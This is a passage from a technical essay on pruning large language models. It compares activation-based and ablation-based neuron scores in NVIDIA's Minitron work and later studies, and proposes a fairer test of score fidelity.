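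They tried nine ways to combine activations over tokens and samples. Before retraining, the loss was 7.18 for the version they chose and 8.73 for a poorer one (perplexities of about 1,300 and 6,200). The chosen version still had the lower loss after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. This is direct evidence that the choice of neurons can matter after retraining, though it comes from only one pair of models.

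Other early differences disappeared or reversed during retraining. Cutting the residual stream in one, two or four rounds, with scores recomputed between rounds, gave losses of 5.43, 5.55 and 5.24 before retraining, but all three models reached 1.92 afterward. A model pruned in both depth and width started closer to the original than one pruned only in width, but fell behind within about 200 training steps. When Muralidharan and colleagues compared candidate shapes for the 8-billion-parameter model, the ranking kept changing for about 300 steps.

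The retraining method mattered more than any of these choices. With equal computation, a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from the original scored 37.8 percent on MMLU after distillation and 24.6 percent after ordinary training, where guessing would score 25 percent.

NVIDIA has kept using the approach. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied it to Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, with all the width pruning in one step. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes how the company reduced a model from 56 to 47 billion parameters. The developers scored layers by sequential ablation, removing each one in turn and measuring the change in the final embedding. They scored the far more numerous feed-forward neurons with Minitron's activation score. The smaller model scored 83.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 84.2 for the original. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) selects its final candidate by the loss after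 a short distillation, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) uses the activation score for neurons in a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model. Outside NVIDIA, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines structured pruning and distillation for a Polish model. The success of these models shows that activation scores are good enough when followed by extensive distillation, but it doesn't show that they agree with ablation.

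Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared several methods under the same retraining. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters, and retrained it on another 50 billion. For each pruned architecture, they also trained a model from random weights on all 250 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity and then average accuracy in percent:

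| Method | What it removes | Pruned and retrained | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Single weights | 8.37 / 68.1 | 8.57 / 67.2 |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 8.44 / 67.5 | 8.59 / 66.3 |
| FLAP | Neurons and heads | 7.97 / 66.5 | 8.82 / 65.1 |
| Minitron, width | Neurons and residual-stream entries | 9.01 / 66.3 | 8.69 / 67.5 |
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 9.41 / 64.4 | 9.01 / 66.2 |

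Wanda and SparseGPT differ in accuracy by 0.6 points, which is probably noise, since the two matching models trained from random weights differ by 0.9. Accuracy depended more on what a method removes than on how it scores single weights.

Comparing FLAP with Minitron's width pruning comes closer to comparing neuron scores. FLAP multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation $h_k$ by the norm of its output weights $w_k$. Replacing the activation with its mean changes the layer's output by a vector whose squared length averages $\mathrm{Var}(h_k)\,\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ per token, so FLAP's score is close to a layer-local score for mean ablation. Minitron's score is based on activation alone. FLAP reached a much lower perplexity than Minitron, though their accuracies were almost the same. FLAP's architecture did slightly worse than Minitron's when trained from random weights, so the perplexity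 advantage must come from what the pruned model kept. But the score may not be the reason, because FLAP left the residual stream at full width and Minitron narrowed it by a quarter.

For both forms of Minitron, the model trained from random weights did better than the pruned one. The model trained from random weights inherited no neurons, so a pruned model can be accurate after retraining whether or not the scores identified the right neurons.

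### Inferring a score's fidelity from a pruned network

Even without retraining, a score that better approximates ablating one neuron at a time can produce a worse pruned network. Let the output be $\min(1, a+b) + 0.1c$, with all three activations equal to 1, and suppose an engineer must remove two neurons. Ablating $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone lowers the output by 0, 0 or 0.1 respectively, so the engineer removes $a$ and $b$, and the output drops by 1. With a score that wrongly rates $a$ as important, the engineer removes $b$ and $c$ instead, and the output drops by only 0.1.

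An unfaithful score can also go unnoticed, because misordering the neurons that are kept doesn't change the pruned network. This matters for methods like PLND, whose users want the top fraction of a percent of neurons.

If removing the small share of weights that one score ranks lowest destroys a model, and another score can find an equally large share that is safe to remove, the first score has probably ranked some vital weights near the bottom. Magnitude pruning failed this way on OPT-175B, where it preserved accuracy only up to about 10 percent sparsity, while SparseGPT reached 60 percent with a similar rise in perplexity.

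A fairer test of neuron scores would use each score to remove the same small number of neurons from one layer, without adjusting or retraining the rest of the network. The comparison should include removing random neurons and removing those that change the output least when removed one at a time. For one feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B, measuring each neuron's effect on 100 texts of 100 tokens takes 1.1 million forward passes, or a little over four hours on the processor assumed earlier.
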